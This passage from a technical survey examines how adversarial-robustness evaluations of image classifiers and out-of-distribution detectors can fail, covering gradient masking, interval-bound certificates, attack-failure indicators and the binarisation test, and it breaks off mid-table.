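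The attack worked on the untrained detectors, which makes a simple bug unlikely. But on the trained ones, its success rate generally fell as the budget grew, a clear sign that it missed adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, orthogonal PGD succeeded up to 17% of the time at some budgets, but at most 5% of the time at 16/255. Every image within a small budget is also within a larger one, so the true success rate cannot fall as the budget grows. For the detector with the 17% result, the true rate at 16/255 is at least 17% if the threshold stayed the same. The evaluation could have corrected this by keeping the successes from smaller budgets as candidates at larger ones.

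A possible explanation is the step size of 0.03, which is almost half the training budget and nearly all of an 8/255 budget, so a signed attack reaches the edge of the budget in a step or two. The detectors may have learned to recognise large changes made in coarse steps, as one of Yin and colleagues' aeroplane detectors seems to have done. Random restarts might not reveal this, because most random points within the full budget already differ greatly from the original photograph. Smaller steps from the unchanged photograph would be a better test.

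*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* also presents the attack's loss as evidence of robustness. After training, the loss levelled off within a few steps, at values orders of magnitude higher than before. Both a robust detector and one with misleading gradients would produce this pattern. A gradient-free search would help to tell them apart.

There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a system with a detector that is robust at a budget of $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier, without a reject option, that is equally robust at $\epsilon/2$. Given an image $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon/2$ of the original $x$, the new classifier works as follows:

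1. If the system accepts $\hat{x}$, use its label.
2. Otherwise, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the system accepts, and use that label.

The search always finds an image, because the original photograph is within the search radius and the system accepts it. Any image it finds is within $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$ of the original, and the system correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance, so the new classifier is also correct.

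One of RADAR's CIFAR-10 classifiers is 94.2% accurate on clean images, and its detector rejects 5% of them, so the system correctly labels and accepts at least 89%. The RADAR paper reports that attacks at 16/255 almost never succeed against this pair. If no attack of that size could do better, Tramèr's construction would give a classifier with a robust accuracy of about 89% at 8/255. That would be surprising, because the best result in 2021 without extra training data was about 79% at 4/255, a perturbation half as large.

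This does not disprove RADAR's results, because the search in the second step is far too slow to run. But Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited by a lack of data rather than computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. When he applied the same check to 14 published detectors, the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best known, and later attacks completely broke many of those detectors.

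No independent re-test of RADAR seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Papers that test newer detectors with orthogonal PGD have reported much lower figures. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), for example, reports 33.7% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false-positive rate.

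## Flat detector scores and provable bounds

A CIFAR-10 classifier can recognise dogs and cats but has no class for chimpanzees. If someone gives it a photograph of one, it still has to pick one of its ten classes, and it may pick "dog" with high confidence. An *out-of-distribution detector* tries to reject inputs that are unlike the training data. The simplest kind uses the classifier's own confidence as its score. If the logits are $f_1,\dots,f_K$, the confidence is the highest softmax probability,

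$$\mathrm{Conf}(x)=\max_k\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{f_l(x)}},$$

and the system rejects any image whose confidence is below a threshold. With ten classes, the confidence cannot be lower than 10%.

Some of these detectors have scores that are exactly constant over much of the perturbation budget, so an attack that starts in a flat region has no gradient to follow. Others have a proven lower bound on the AUC under attack, which limits how much further a failed attack could have reduced it.

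### Attacks that raise confidence

Ordinary classifiers are often confident about unfamiliar images. A training method called Outlier Exposure reduces this confidence by showing the classifier a large collection of unrelated photographs and penalising confident answers on them. It works well on unaltered images, but an attacker can start from the chimpanzee photograph and use PGD to raise the classifier's confidence until the system accepts the image. The cat detector of Yin and colleagues faces much the same attack, except that its outliers are images from every other class.

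Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, attacked outliers in this way and also lowered the confidence on familiar images, so that the detector would wrongly reject them. With a budget of one level out of 255 and ten steps, the false-positive rate of Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10 rose by 95.52 percentage points. (Familiar images are the positive class here, so a false positive is an outlier that the detector accepts.)

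### Why the score can be flat

Many image classifiers use the ReLU activation function, $\max(0,a)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If every unit in a layer receives a negative number, the layer outputs only zeros, everything after it is constant, and the gradient is exactly zero at every pixel. Unlike numerical saturation, this happens even in exact arithmetic, so attacking the logits instead of the probabilities does not help.

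A good classifier is unlikely to be flat around familiar images, because it has to distinguish dogs from cats. Training encourages flatness around outliers, such as an image of a chimpanzee. The classifier should give that image low confidence, and a robust one should do the same for every nearby image. Switching off a whole layer is one way to achieve that.

If the score were flat over the whole budget, the detector would be robust on that image. The danger is a score that is flat nearly everywhere but high in one corner. Suppose an MNIST-sized image has 784 pixels, each of which may change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the only useful unit switches on when the average brightness rises by 0.15. Brightening every pixel by 0.3 switches it on. But a random start changes each pixel independently, so the changes nearly cancel and the average typically moves by about 0.006, which means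 that even millions of random restarts would all begin where the score is flat.

### Chosen starts and transferred images

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, ran into this problem when they attacked several detectors, including their own. They used Auto-PGD, which sets its step size automatically, with 500 steps and five restarts on 1,000 outlier images from each test set. On MNIST, where the perturbation budget was 0.3, a random start drawn from the full budget often moved the image into a flat region. They therefore drew the starting points from within 0.01 of the original image.

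Most of the MNIST outliers were in flat regions before any change, so Bitterwolf and colleagues added a second attack that starts from a high-contrast version of the image. Pixels brighter than 0.7 become 1, and all others darken by 0.3, to a minimum of 0. They found that these images were more likely to have usable gradients. This may be because MNIST's digits are bright strokes on black.

From there, the attack takes up to 200 steps, starting with a step size of 0.1. If a step fails to raise the confidence, the attack undoes it and halves the step size. After a successful step, it increases the step size by 10%. Without this rule, one long step could carry the image back into a flat region and end the search.

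Finally, they started attacks from the best images found against each of the other models. For each outlier, they kept the highest confidence that any attack had reached. The transferred images mattered most for CEDA, which looked much more robust without them. Outlier Exposure did not, although its training objective is nearly the same, and the difference surprised Bitterwolf and colleagues.

They warn that with poor starting points "non-robust OOD detection models can easily appear to be robust". A small restart gap is therefore weak evidence of robustness on a detector with large flat regions. On such a detector, one attack run from the unchanged image may do better than fifty runs from random points.

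Flat scores also affect the AUC calculation, because two images can have the same score. The standard formula counts a tie as half a correct ranking, so a detector that gives every image the same score gets an AUC of 0.5. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest a conservative version that counts ties as errors. For all the models they reported, the two versions gave the same AUC.

### Interval bound propagation

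*Interval bound propagation* puts a ceiling on the score without searching for an attack. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take within the budget, then works out, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each unit's output. For the top of a unit's range, it combines the highest values of the inputs with positive weights and the lowest values of those with negative weights. The bottom of the range uses the opposite choice:

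$$\overline{x}^{(l)}=\sigma\left(W_+\overline{x}^{(l-1)}+W_-\underline{x}^{(l-1)}+b\right),\qquad \underline{x}^{(l)}=\sigma\left(W_+\underline{x}^{(l-1)}+W_-\overline{x}^{(l-1)}+b\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is ReLU, $b$ is the layer's constant term, and $W_+$ and $W_-$ contain its positive and negative weights, each with the other weights set to zero. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) gives the formulas in this form. The 2020 paper has a misprint in the second formula.

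A made-up network with two pixels and two hidden units shows how this works. The pixels have values of 0.5 and 0.4, and each may change by 0.1.

| Quantity | Original image | Computed range |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel $a$ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Pixel $c$ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| $h_1=\max(0,\,a-c)$ | 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 |
| $h_2=\max(0,\,a+c-0.5)$ | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Score $=h_1-h_2$ | −0.3 | −0.6 to 0.1 |

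No image within the budget can score above 0.1. If the detector accepts only scores of 0.2 or more, this proves that no attack on the image can succeed.

The true maximum is lower, at −0.1. The computed ceiling combines the highest $h_1$, which needs $a=0.6$, with the lowest $h_2$, which needs $a=0.4$, and no image has both values of $a$. With a threshold of 0, the detector would be safe on this image but the bound could not prove it. Each further layer can widen the gap between the ceiling and the true maximum, so in a deep network the ceiling is often too high to be useful.

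For a classifier's confidence, the method bounds the differences between logits. If $u_{kl}$ is the computed ceiling on $f_k-f_l$, then every image $x'$ within the budget satisfies

$$\mathrm{Conf}(x')\le\max_k\frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{-u_{kl}}}.$$

If none of ten logits can exceed another by more than 0.97, for example, the confidence cannot exceed about 22.7%. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved this ceiling for a chimpanzee photograph with a perturbation budget of 0.01, or about 2.6 levels out of 255. An attack within that budget made Outlier Exposure overconfident on the same photograph.

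Ceilings this low come from GOOD, a method that trains the classifier to reduce them on outliers. GOOD100 applies this training to every outlier. GOOD80 applies it to the 80% with the lowest ceilings and uses an ordinary penalty on the rest, because the outlier set still contained some photographs of CIFAR-10's own classes.

### Guaranteed and adversarial AUC

The worst-case AUC is the AUC when each outlier gets the highest confidence that any image within its budget can have. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, but two other figures bracket it:

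$$\text{guaranteed AUC}\;\le\;\text{worst-case AUC}\;\le\;\text{adversarial AUC}.$$

The guaranteed AUC uses the confidence ceilings from interval bound propagation, and the adversarial AUC uses the highest confidences that the attacks reached. Suppose five clean images have confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and an attack raises one outlier's confidence to 0.4. That is below four of the five clean images, so the adversarial AUC on this outlier is 0.8. If the outlier's ceiling is 0.65, which is below only three of them, the guaranteed AUC is 0.6.

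Here are some of the results from Bitterwolf and colleagues. ACET trains on attacked outliers but proves nothing about them.

| Model | Familiar images | Outliers | Clean AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| ACET | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 |
| GOOD80 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
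| GOOD100 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |
| GOOD100 | MNIST | Grey CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| GOOD100 | MNIST | Clothing | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.780 |
| GOOD100 | MNIST | Letters | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |

For GOOD100 on grey CIFAR-10 images, the interval is only 0.005 wide. No better attack, with any number of restarts, could lower the AUC much further. (The adversarial figure comes from 1,000 images and the guaranteed one from the full test set, so sampling error could account for differences this small.)

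With letters as the outliers, the interval for the same classifier runs from 0.033 to 0.538. The attack may have missed many adversarial examples, or the bound may be very loose, and it is impossible to tell which from the two figures. ACET appears more robust than GOOD100 on CIFAR-10, but its true worst-case AUC could be anywhere from 0 to 0.745.

A later test of the same model shows that even a careful attack can fall well short. In 2021, Meinke and colleagues attacked the released GOOD80 model again, using several kinds of PGD and 5,000 queries of the square-patch search. Some PGD runs started from a low-contrast version of the image, others from random points or points very close to the original. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, they measured an adversarial AUC of 0.639, although the 2020 attack had already lowered it to 0.482. The guaranteed AUC hardly changed, at 0.425 compared with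 0.423 before.

The two tests used different samples of 1,000 images, but sampling error is far too small to explain a difference of 0.157. The newer attack missed a large share of the adversarial examples despite using more kinds of search. It may have missed them because it did not try images transferred from other models, which its description doesn't mention. Meinke and colleagues note that GOOD's confidence is hard to attack because the attacker has to raise the probability of an essentially random class.

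### A cheaper provable detector

GOOD requires the whole classifier to be simple enough for useful bounds, which costs accuracy. Meinke and colleagues avoid this with ProoD, which has two separate networks. A small one with five layers estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an image is familiar, and they train it using interval bounds. The other is an ordinary classifier of any design, with class probabilities $p_k(x)$. The combined output is

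$$q(x)\,p_k(x)+\frac{1-q(x)}{K}.$$

Even if an attacker makes the classifier completely certain, the confidence cannot exceed $q+(1-q)/K$. With ten classes and a proof that $q$ stays below 0.2, the confidence is at most 0.28, and only the small network that computes $q$ needs a bound.

On CIFAR-10, ProoD had 94.99% accuracy, about the same as an ordinary classifier, while a version of GOOD80 trained on the same outliers had 87.39%. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, ProoD's clean AUC was 0.898, and its worst-case AUC was between 0.461 and 0.468 at a budget of 0.01. The attack was therefore almost as strong as possible, and it made the detector slightly worse than random guessing on the altered outliers.

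The result is worse at a practical threshold, where the system accepts 95% of familiar images. At that threshold it rejects every unaltered classroom photograph, but it accepts 98.7% of them after the attack alters them. Meinke and colleagues say that no current method gives a useful guarantee on this acceptance rate.

On images of random noise, ProoD's interval was much wider, from 0.350 to 0.947. The small network's adversarial and guaranteed AUCs on the same noise were both 0.467, so its bound was tight. ProoD's gap must therefore come from the assumption that an attacker can make the ordinary classifier certain. The attack on ProoD evidently did not achieve this, but Meinke and colleagues suspect that a stronger one could.

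They also found that two earlier detectors, ATOM and ACET, were much weaker than reported. ATOM's developers had claimed a nearly perfect AUC under attacks with a budget of 8/255. The new attack, with a smaller budget of 0.01, lowered the AUC of the released ATOM model for CIFAR-10 to 0.144, with CIFAR-100 as the outliers. The AUC of the released ACET model for CIFAR-100 fell to 0.002, with CIFAR-10 as the outliers.

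### Recent detectors without bounds

Most newer detectors are still tested only with attacks. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) train a classifier to give stable answers on both familiar images and outliers when an attacker alters them. Their standard test uses 40 steps of PGD from one random start, with a budget of 8/255. To argue that masked gradients do not explain the results, they compare this attack with two that do not use HALO's gradients. One transfers images made against another detector, ATD, and the other is a version of Square Attack with 1,000 iterations. In the table, CIFAR-10 is the familiar dataset and the attacker alters both familiar images and outliers.

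| Attack on HALO | AUC, CIFAR-100 outliers | AUC, house-number outliers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.857 | 0.950 |
| PGD on HALO itself | 0.455 | 0.575 |
| Images transferred from ATD | 0.692 | 0.835 |
| Square Attack | 0.686 | 0.808 |

If HALO's gradients were badly misleading, one of the other attacks would probably have done better than PGD. Both did much worse, which makes severe masking unlikely. A longer search and transferred images from more than one model would make the evidence stronger. The search ran for 1,000 iterations, only a fifth of what Meinke and colleagues used. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report each attack separately. Taking the most harmful result for each image would show whether the weaker attacks succeeded on any images where PGD failed.

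They found that the average AUC hardly changed between 40 and 120 steps, but a stuck attack would give the same result.

AROS, described by Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, has much higher reported robustness. It passes an image's features through a layer designed to pull small disturbances back towards a stable point. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, its AUC was 0.801 under PGD with 1,000 steps and ten random starts, and 0.764 under an adaptive version of AutoAttack. The attacker could alter both kinds of image within a budget of 8/255.

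The stability theory does not guarantee these figures. It implies that disturbances below some size die away, but it does not give the size of pixel change this allows. The pull towards a stable point that damps these disturbances could also shrink the gradients an attacker needs.

An experiment by Mirzaei and Mathis adds to this concern: when they replaced the adversarially trained feature network with an ordinary one, the AUC under attack was still 0.567. Small changes to an image can usually alter an undefended network's features a great deal, so an attacker should be able to copy the features of a familiar image and get an outlier accepted. A good test would bypass the stabilising layer and optimise the features directly.

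### Certified detectors in 2025 and 2026

Later research on provable detection has used other kinds of bound. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, distinguishes exact methods such as interval bound propagation from randomised smoothing, whose guarantees hold only with high probability because they depend on a sample of noisy copies of the input.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) adapts smoothing to software features, which are often either present or absent. The method removes some groups of features, adds noise to others, and takes a majority vote over the results. A confidence interval for the vote gives a guarantee within a limited radius.

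*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) works with classifiers that are already trained and relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast an output can change as the input changes. If a score is 2 away from the threshold and can change by at most 10 per unit of distance in the input, no input change smaller than 0.2 can move the score across the threshold.

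A gap between certified and measured robustness is still easy to misread. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) measured robustness up to 30 percentage points higher than its certified accuracy, and attributed the difference to a conservative statistical bound based on 200 samples. A weak attack could equally explain the gap, since the paper transferred its adversarial examples from a different kind of model. The two figures also use different norms, $L_\infty$ for the attack and $L_2$ for the certificate, so they are not upper and lower bounds on the same quantity.

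The provable bounds for image detectors hold only under narrow conditions. Meinke and colleagues trained ProoD for pixel changes of at most 2.6/255. At the common budget of 8/255, its guaranteed AUC with CIFAR-100 as the outliers fell to 0.392. The guarantees cover changes to outliers but not to familiar images, and they apply only to changes measured in the $L_\infty$ norm.

Useful bounds usually require special training too. Meinke and colleagues had no useful upper bound on the confidence of detectors trained without it, and recorded a guaranteed AUC of 0 for them. The asymmetrical detectors of Yin and colleagues also lacked this training, so interval bounds would probably be too loose to show how much their restart tests missed. When Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100, the resulting classifiers had less than 25% accuracy.

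## Other tests of whether an attack has failed

Most detectors have no useful provable bound, so an evaluator needs other ways to tell a strong detector from a failed attack. The simplest is to compare the results of different attacks, because some combinations should not occur if the attacks are working. More thorough tests record what happens while an attack runs, or plant an adversarial example in the model and check whether the attack finds it.

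### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a model may be masking its gradients:

1. One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
2. Attacks that do not use the model's gradients succeed more often than attacks that do.
3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
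5. Raising the perturbation budget does not raise the success rate.

Carlini and colleagues included similar checks in their 2019 guidelines. They also recommend plotting accuracy over a range of budgets.

Three of these signs appear in the ballot classifiers with zero gradients. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, two versions of the ResNet-20 network classify ballot bubbles as filled or empty. One version was trained only on clear marks, and the other on ambiguous marks as well. The table gives their accuracy on clear bubbles at four $L_\infty$ budgets.

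| Training marks and attack | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, one step, cross-entropy | 100% | 99.5% | 50% | 0% |
| Clear, PGD, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear, Auto-PGD, logit difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50% | 0% |
| Clear and ambiguous, PGD, cross-entropy | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| Clear and ambiguous, Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
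| Clear and ambiguous, Auto-PGD, logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace an empty bubble with a filled one, so every attack should succeed. The second network still had 16.6% accuracy under PGD and 64.4% under Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD also did worse as its budget grew, although every adversarial example it had found at 4/255 was still within the larger limits. On the first network, PGD failed on every image at every budget, while a single-step attack succeeded on half of them at 64/255. Changing Auto-PGD's loss removed all three signs of a failed attack.

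The one-step result is odd because the researchers measured this network's gradients on 1,000 clean bubbles and found that every one was exactly zero at the start of the attack. A one-step attack should not have moved either, so the two attacks probably differed in more than the number of steps. An evaluator who makes this comparison should use the same loss and starting point for both attacks. Even then, the comparison misses any masking that stops both.

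The unlimited-budget test also works for a system with a detector, but only if the attacker may change each pixel by up to the full range of values. With a limit of half the range, an attacker can turn any photograph into a uniform grey square, but a detector can reject the square. With the full range, the attacker can replace a photograph of a dog with a clean photograph of a cat that the system accepts, so any robust accuracy above zero suggests that the attack has failed.

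An attack can pass this test and still fail at small budgets. Against a ballot classifier called Twins, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy to 0% at 8/255 and at every larger budget. At 4/255, accuracy was 24.3% with that loss and 1.1% with the logit-difference loss. A plot of accuracy against budget for the cross-entropy attack would have looked normal, even though its first point was 23 percentage points too high.

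In random sampling, the evaluator draws perhaps 100,000 points within the budget and checks each one against the whole system. If any point succeeds on an image that PGD failed to break, that is a clear warning that PGD is not working properly, but a lack of successes is only weak evidence that it is. Suppose an adversarial example requires 50 particular pixel values to move in the right direction. A random point has all 50 right with probability $2^{-50}$, or about one in $10^{15}$, whereas PGD can get them right in a single step.

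Gradient-free searches and transferred images are stronger checks. The evaluator should compare them with PGD image by image, because overall success rates can hide PGD's failures. Suppose PGD breaks 60 of 100 images and the square-patch search breaks 50. If 15 of those 50 are images that PGD missed, PGD is failing on at least 15% of the sample, despite its higher overall success rate. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, flags an evaluation if the classifier's accuracy is lower under the square-patch search than under the gradient attacks. Pintor and colleagues point out that this flag can miss flawed evaluations, because gradient-free searches need a lot of computation to succeed. Randomness can also defeat these searches, as it did in the ensembles with a front end.

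### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues look for faults in the attack's own records. They define six indicators, each with a suggested fix.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is exactly zero or the program cannot compute it | Replace the faulty component on the backward pass |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, very close to the image | Average the loss over random noise |
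| Silent success | The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned an image that is not one | Return the best image from the whole path |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps brought at least 1% of the total improvement | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a simplified copy of the system but not the real one | Include every component in the attack |
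| Unconstrained attack failure | An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails | Change the loss |

The second indicator compares the loss at the image, $L_0$, with the losses $L_1,\dots,L_{100}$ at random points within a distance of about 0.001:

$$V(x)=\min\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\;1\right).$$

$V$ averaged 0.41 on the k-winners-take-all network, whose output jumps between plateaus, and 0.0006 on an adversarially trained classifier. A classifier whose gradients round to zero has a $V$ of zero because its loss is flat, so the first two indicators detect opposite problems.

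The fourth indicator tracks the best loss so far. In this formula the attack lowers the loss, and $\hat L^{(i)}$ is the lowest value it has reached by step $i$ of $n$:

$$D(x)=\frac{\left|\hat L^{(n)}-\hat L^{(n-10)}\right|}{\max_i\hat L^{(i)}-\min_i\hat L^{(i)}}.$$

Suppose an attack on the dog photograph lowers the loss from 5.0 to 2.0 in 90 steps and to 1.9 in the next ten. Then $D=0.1/3.1$, or 3.2%, and the attack needs more steps. A ten-step attack always has a $D$ of 1 if it makes any progress, because the last ten steps are the whole run. An attack that gets stuck early has a $D$ of zero and passes, so this indicator doesn't distinguish an attack that has finished searching from one that is stuck.

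Attacks often fail to transfer because they ignore the detector and target only the classifier, which is a simplified copy of the full defence. If many images fool the classifier but the detector rejects them, the evaluator has measured resistance only to an attack that ignores the detector.

Pintor and colleagues first check a sample of ten images for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, because either problem would make a full attack pointless. After running the attack, they check for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If none of these explains the failure, they try an unlimited budget, again on ten images. A sample this small can miss a problem, because an unlimited attack that fails on 5% of all images will succeed on all ten about 60% of the time.

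They re-evaluated seven defences whose original tests they believed to be flawed, using 100 images for each.

| Defence | Robust accuracy, original attack | After fixes | Problems in the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 9% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
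| Random image transformations | 32% | 0% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation |
| Ensemble of varied networks | 48% | 0% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| JPEG compression with an extra output layer | 85% | 1% | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure |
| One check from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | 77% | 1% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
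| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 3% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |

None of the indicators triggered for PGD attacks on an undefended classifier or an adversarially trained one, so they do not flag every attack. On the k-winners-take-all network, two of them still triggered after the fixes. They did so correctly, because the attack could still be improved: Tramèr and colleagues had brought the accuracy close to zero by using ten times as many noisy copies.

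The last two rows of the table are detectors. Deep neural rejection reads the classifier's inner layers and adds a "rejected" class to its outputs. Nobody had broken it before. Its original test used PGD without the sign function, the same fault that Tramèr and colleagues found in the test of *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*. The attack did not converge, and it sometimes got stuck in the "rejected" class. Pintor and colleagues gave the attack more steps and a loss that keeps it out of that class.

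They also tried Auto-PGD on both detectors with two standard losses, cross-entropy and the logit-ratio loss. The logit-ratio loss divides the true class's logit lead over the highest-scoring wrong class by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits.

| Detector | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logit-ratio loss |
|---|---|---|
| One check from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | 3% | 68% |
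| Deep neural rejection | 2% | 20% |

Deep neural rejection gives nearly equal outputs for unusual images, so the logit-ratio loss divides by a number close to zero and stops being useful. An evaluator who chose this loss because it works well on overconfident classifiers would have greatly overestimated the robustness of both detectors. The same attack did far better with cross-entropy, though more random starts might have helped the logit-ratio loss on some images.

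The unlimited-budget indicator is harder to interpret on strong classifiers. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on six published robust models with no limit on the size of the change. It failed on two to five of the ten sample images for five of the models, and on all ten for the sixth. Their conclusion that all six robustness evaluations are unreliable seems too strong, because an attack can have good gradients near the original photograph and poor ones far away, and the published claims concern changes of at most 8/255. Their conclusion is most convincing for the sixth model, whose 90% accuracy at that budget is also suspiciously high.

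The indicators also work for other kinds of data. In a repeat of an attack on a Windows malware detector, 12% of the runs found a working change but then returned one that did not work. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that a different attack may still succeed even when no indicator is triggered.

### Planting an adversarial example

When an attack finds no adversarial example, either the attack failed or there was none to find. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) removes this uncertainty with the binarisation test, which alters the model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then runs the original attack on the altered model. For the dog photograph, with a budget of 8 levels, the test works as follows.

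1. Draw 999 random images inside the budget, leaving a small gap below the 8-level limit. Draw one more image at a corner of the budget, where every pixel value has moved by exactly 8 levels.
2. Pass all of these and the original photograph through the network, and record the features that reach its last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one that has two classes. Train it to put the photograph and the 999 inner images in one class and the corner image in the other. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this photograph.
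4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover about the same range as the old ones. Then move its decision boundary 99.9% of the way from the nearest inner image to the corner image, measured in the feature space.
5. Run the original attack on the altered network, starting as usual, and record whether it changes the label.
6. Draw 400 random images within the budget, and record whether any of them changes the label.

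The altered network keeps nearly all of the defence, including any component that masks gradients. The corner image is an adversarial example by construction, so a good attack should find it or another near it. The attack's score is the share of photographs on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95.

The success rate of random sampling in the last step measures how hard the test is. If random sampling succeeds on most photographs, a poor attack will pass too. More inner images make the test harder, and more planted images make it easier. If the test is too hard, the planted example may be harder to find than the adversarial examples in the real model. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds. The attack passes only if random sampling does much worse at that setting.

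Results on one classifier show that the test can separate weak attacks from strong ones. The classifier's robust accuracy was 32.32% under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under Auto-PGD and 0.71% under FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change. As Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder, the test scores of PGD and Auto-PGD fell, while FAB's stayed at 1.

### The test for detectors

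A planted example must also get past the detector. In the *regular* test, the evaluator draws corner images until the detector accepts one, then plants it. Some attacks copy the features of a clean image from another class, so the evaluator also supplies reference images that the detector accepts. These lie at 1.75 times the budget, and the evaluator trains the new last layer to put them in the same class as the planted image.

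An attack that ignores the detector could pass the regular test, because the detector learned to recognise attacks on the original classifier and may reject very few images in the new two-class problem.

The *inverted* test closes this loophole by reversing the detector's decisions. The evaluator plants a corner image that the detector rejects, and the attack has to find an image that changes the label and triggers the detector. If the detector accepts nearly everything nearby, an attack that ignores it will almost always fail. An attack has to pass both tests. (Anyone copying the method should follow the paper's description, because the pseudocode seems to select rejected images for the regular test.)

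Zimmermann and colleagues applied these tests to thirteen defences, three of them detectors, using 512 CIFAR-10 photographs. The original attack failed the tests for eleven defences. Two of those had not yet been broken, and in both cases the low score pointed to a real problem.

| Defence | Score, original attack | Score, improved attack | Robust accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier trained with guidance from a second model | 0.04 | 1.0 | 60.15% | about 1% |
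| ML-LOO, a detector that measures each input feature's contribution to the output | 0.26 regular, 0.63 inverted | 0.99 | 99% | below 12% |

For the classifier, the code let some of the network's internal averages keep changing, so the network changed during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the averages and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75. For ML-LOO, the original attack did not take the detector into account. The new attack fools the classifier while copying the features of an unattacked image.

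Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the label the classifier predicted rather than from its true label, so it sometimes corrected images that the classifier had already got wrong. The test cannot catch this error because its altered network labels every starting image correctly. In the other, random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

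Reducing the problem to two classes hides another kind of error. The first loss that worked for Yin and colleagues rewarded a high score from any wrong-class detector, but the attacker needed a high score from the detector that matched the classifier's label. With two classes there is only one wrong class, so the two goals are the same, and a version of the test adapted to their system would probably have passed the faulty loss.

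An attack may also fail the test when its measured accuracy is close to the truth. Four of the improved attacks, including the one by Bryniarski and colleagues on the honeypot detector, scored below 0.95 although each had already broken its defence. A low score in such cases suggests that a stronger attack may exist. All thirteen original evaluations had faults, so the study doesn't show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation.

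### Differences between implementations

Implementations of the same attack can differ greatly in strength. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six software libraries and the original researchers' code. They ran each with its default settings wherever possible and allowed at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately.

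Their score compares each attack with the best result that any of the attacks found for each image. Let $\rho$ be the classifier's accuracy on clean images, and let $\epsilon_0$ be the smallest budget at which the combined attacks bring accuracy to zero. If $A$ is the area under one attack's plot of accuracy against budget, from zero to $\epsilon_0$, and $A^*$ is the area for the combined attacks, the score is

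$$\xi=\frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A^*}.$$

For example, with a clean accuracy of 0.9 and an $\epsilon_0$ of 10 levels, $\rho\,\epsilon_0$ is 9. If the combined attacks have an area of 2 and a single attack has an area of 5.5, the single attack scores (9 − 5.5)/(9 − 2), or 50%. An attack that never succeeds within $\epsilon_0$ scores 0%. Cinà and colleagues then average the scores over several classifiers.

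Auto-PGD shows how much the implementation matters:

| Dataset and norm | Stronger implementation | Weaker implementation | Main difference |
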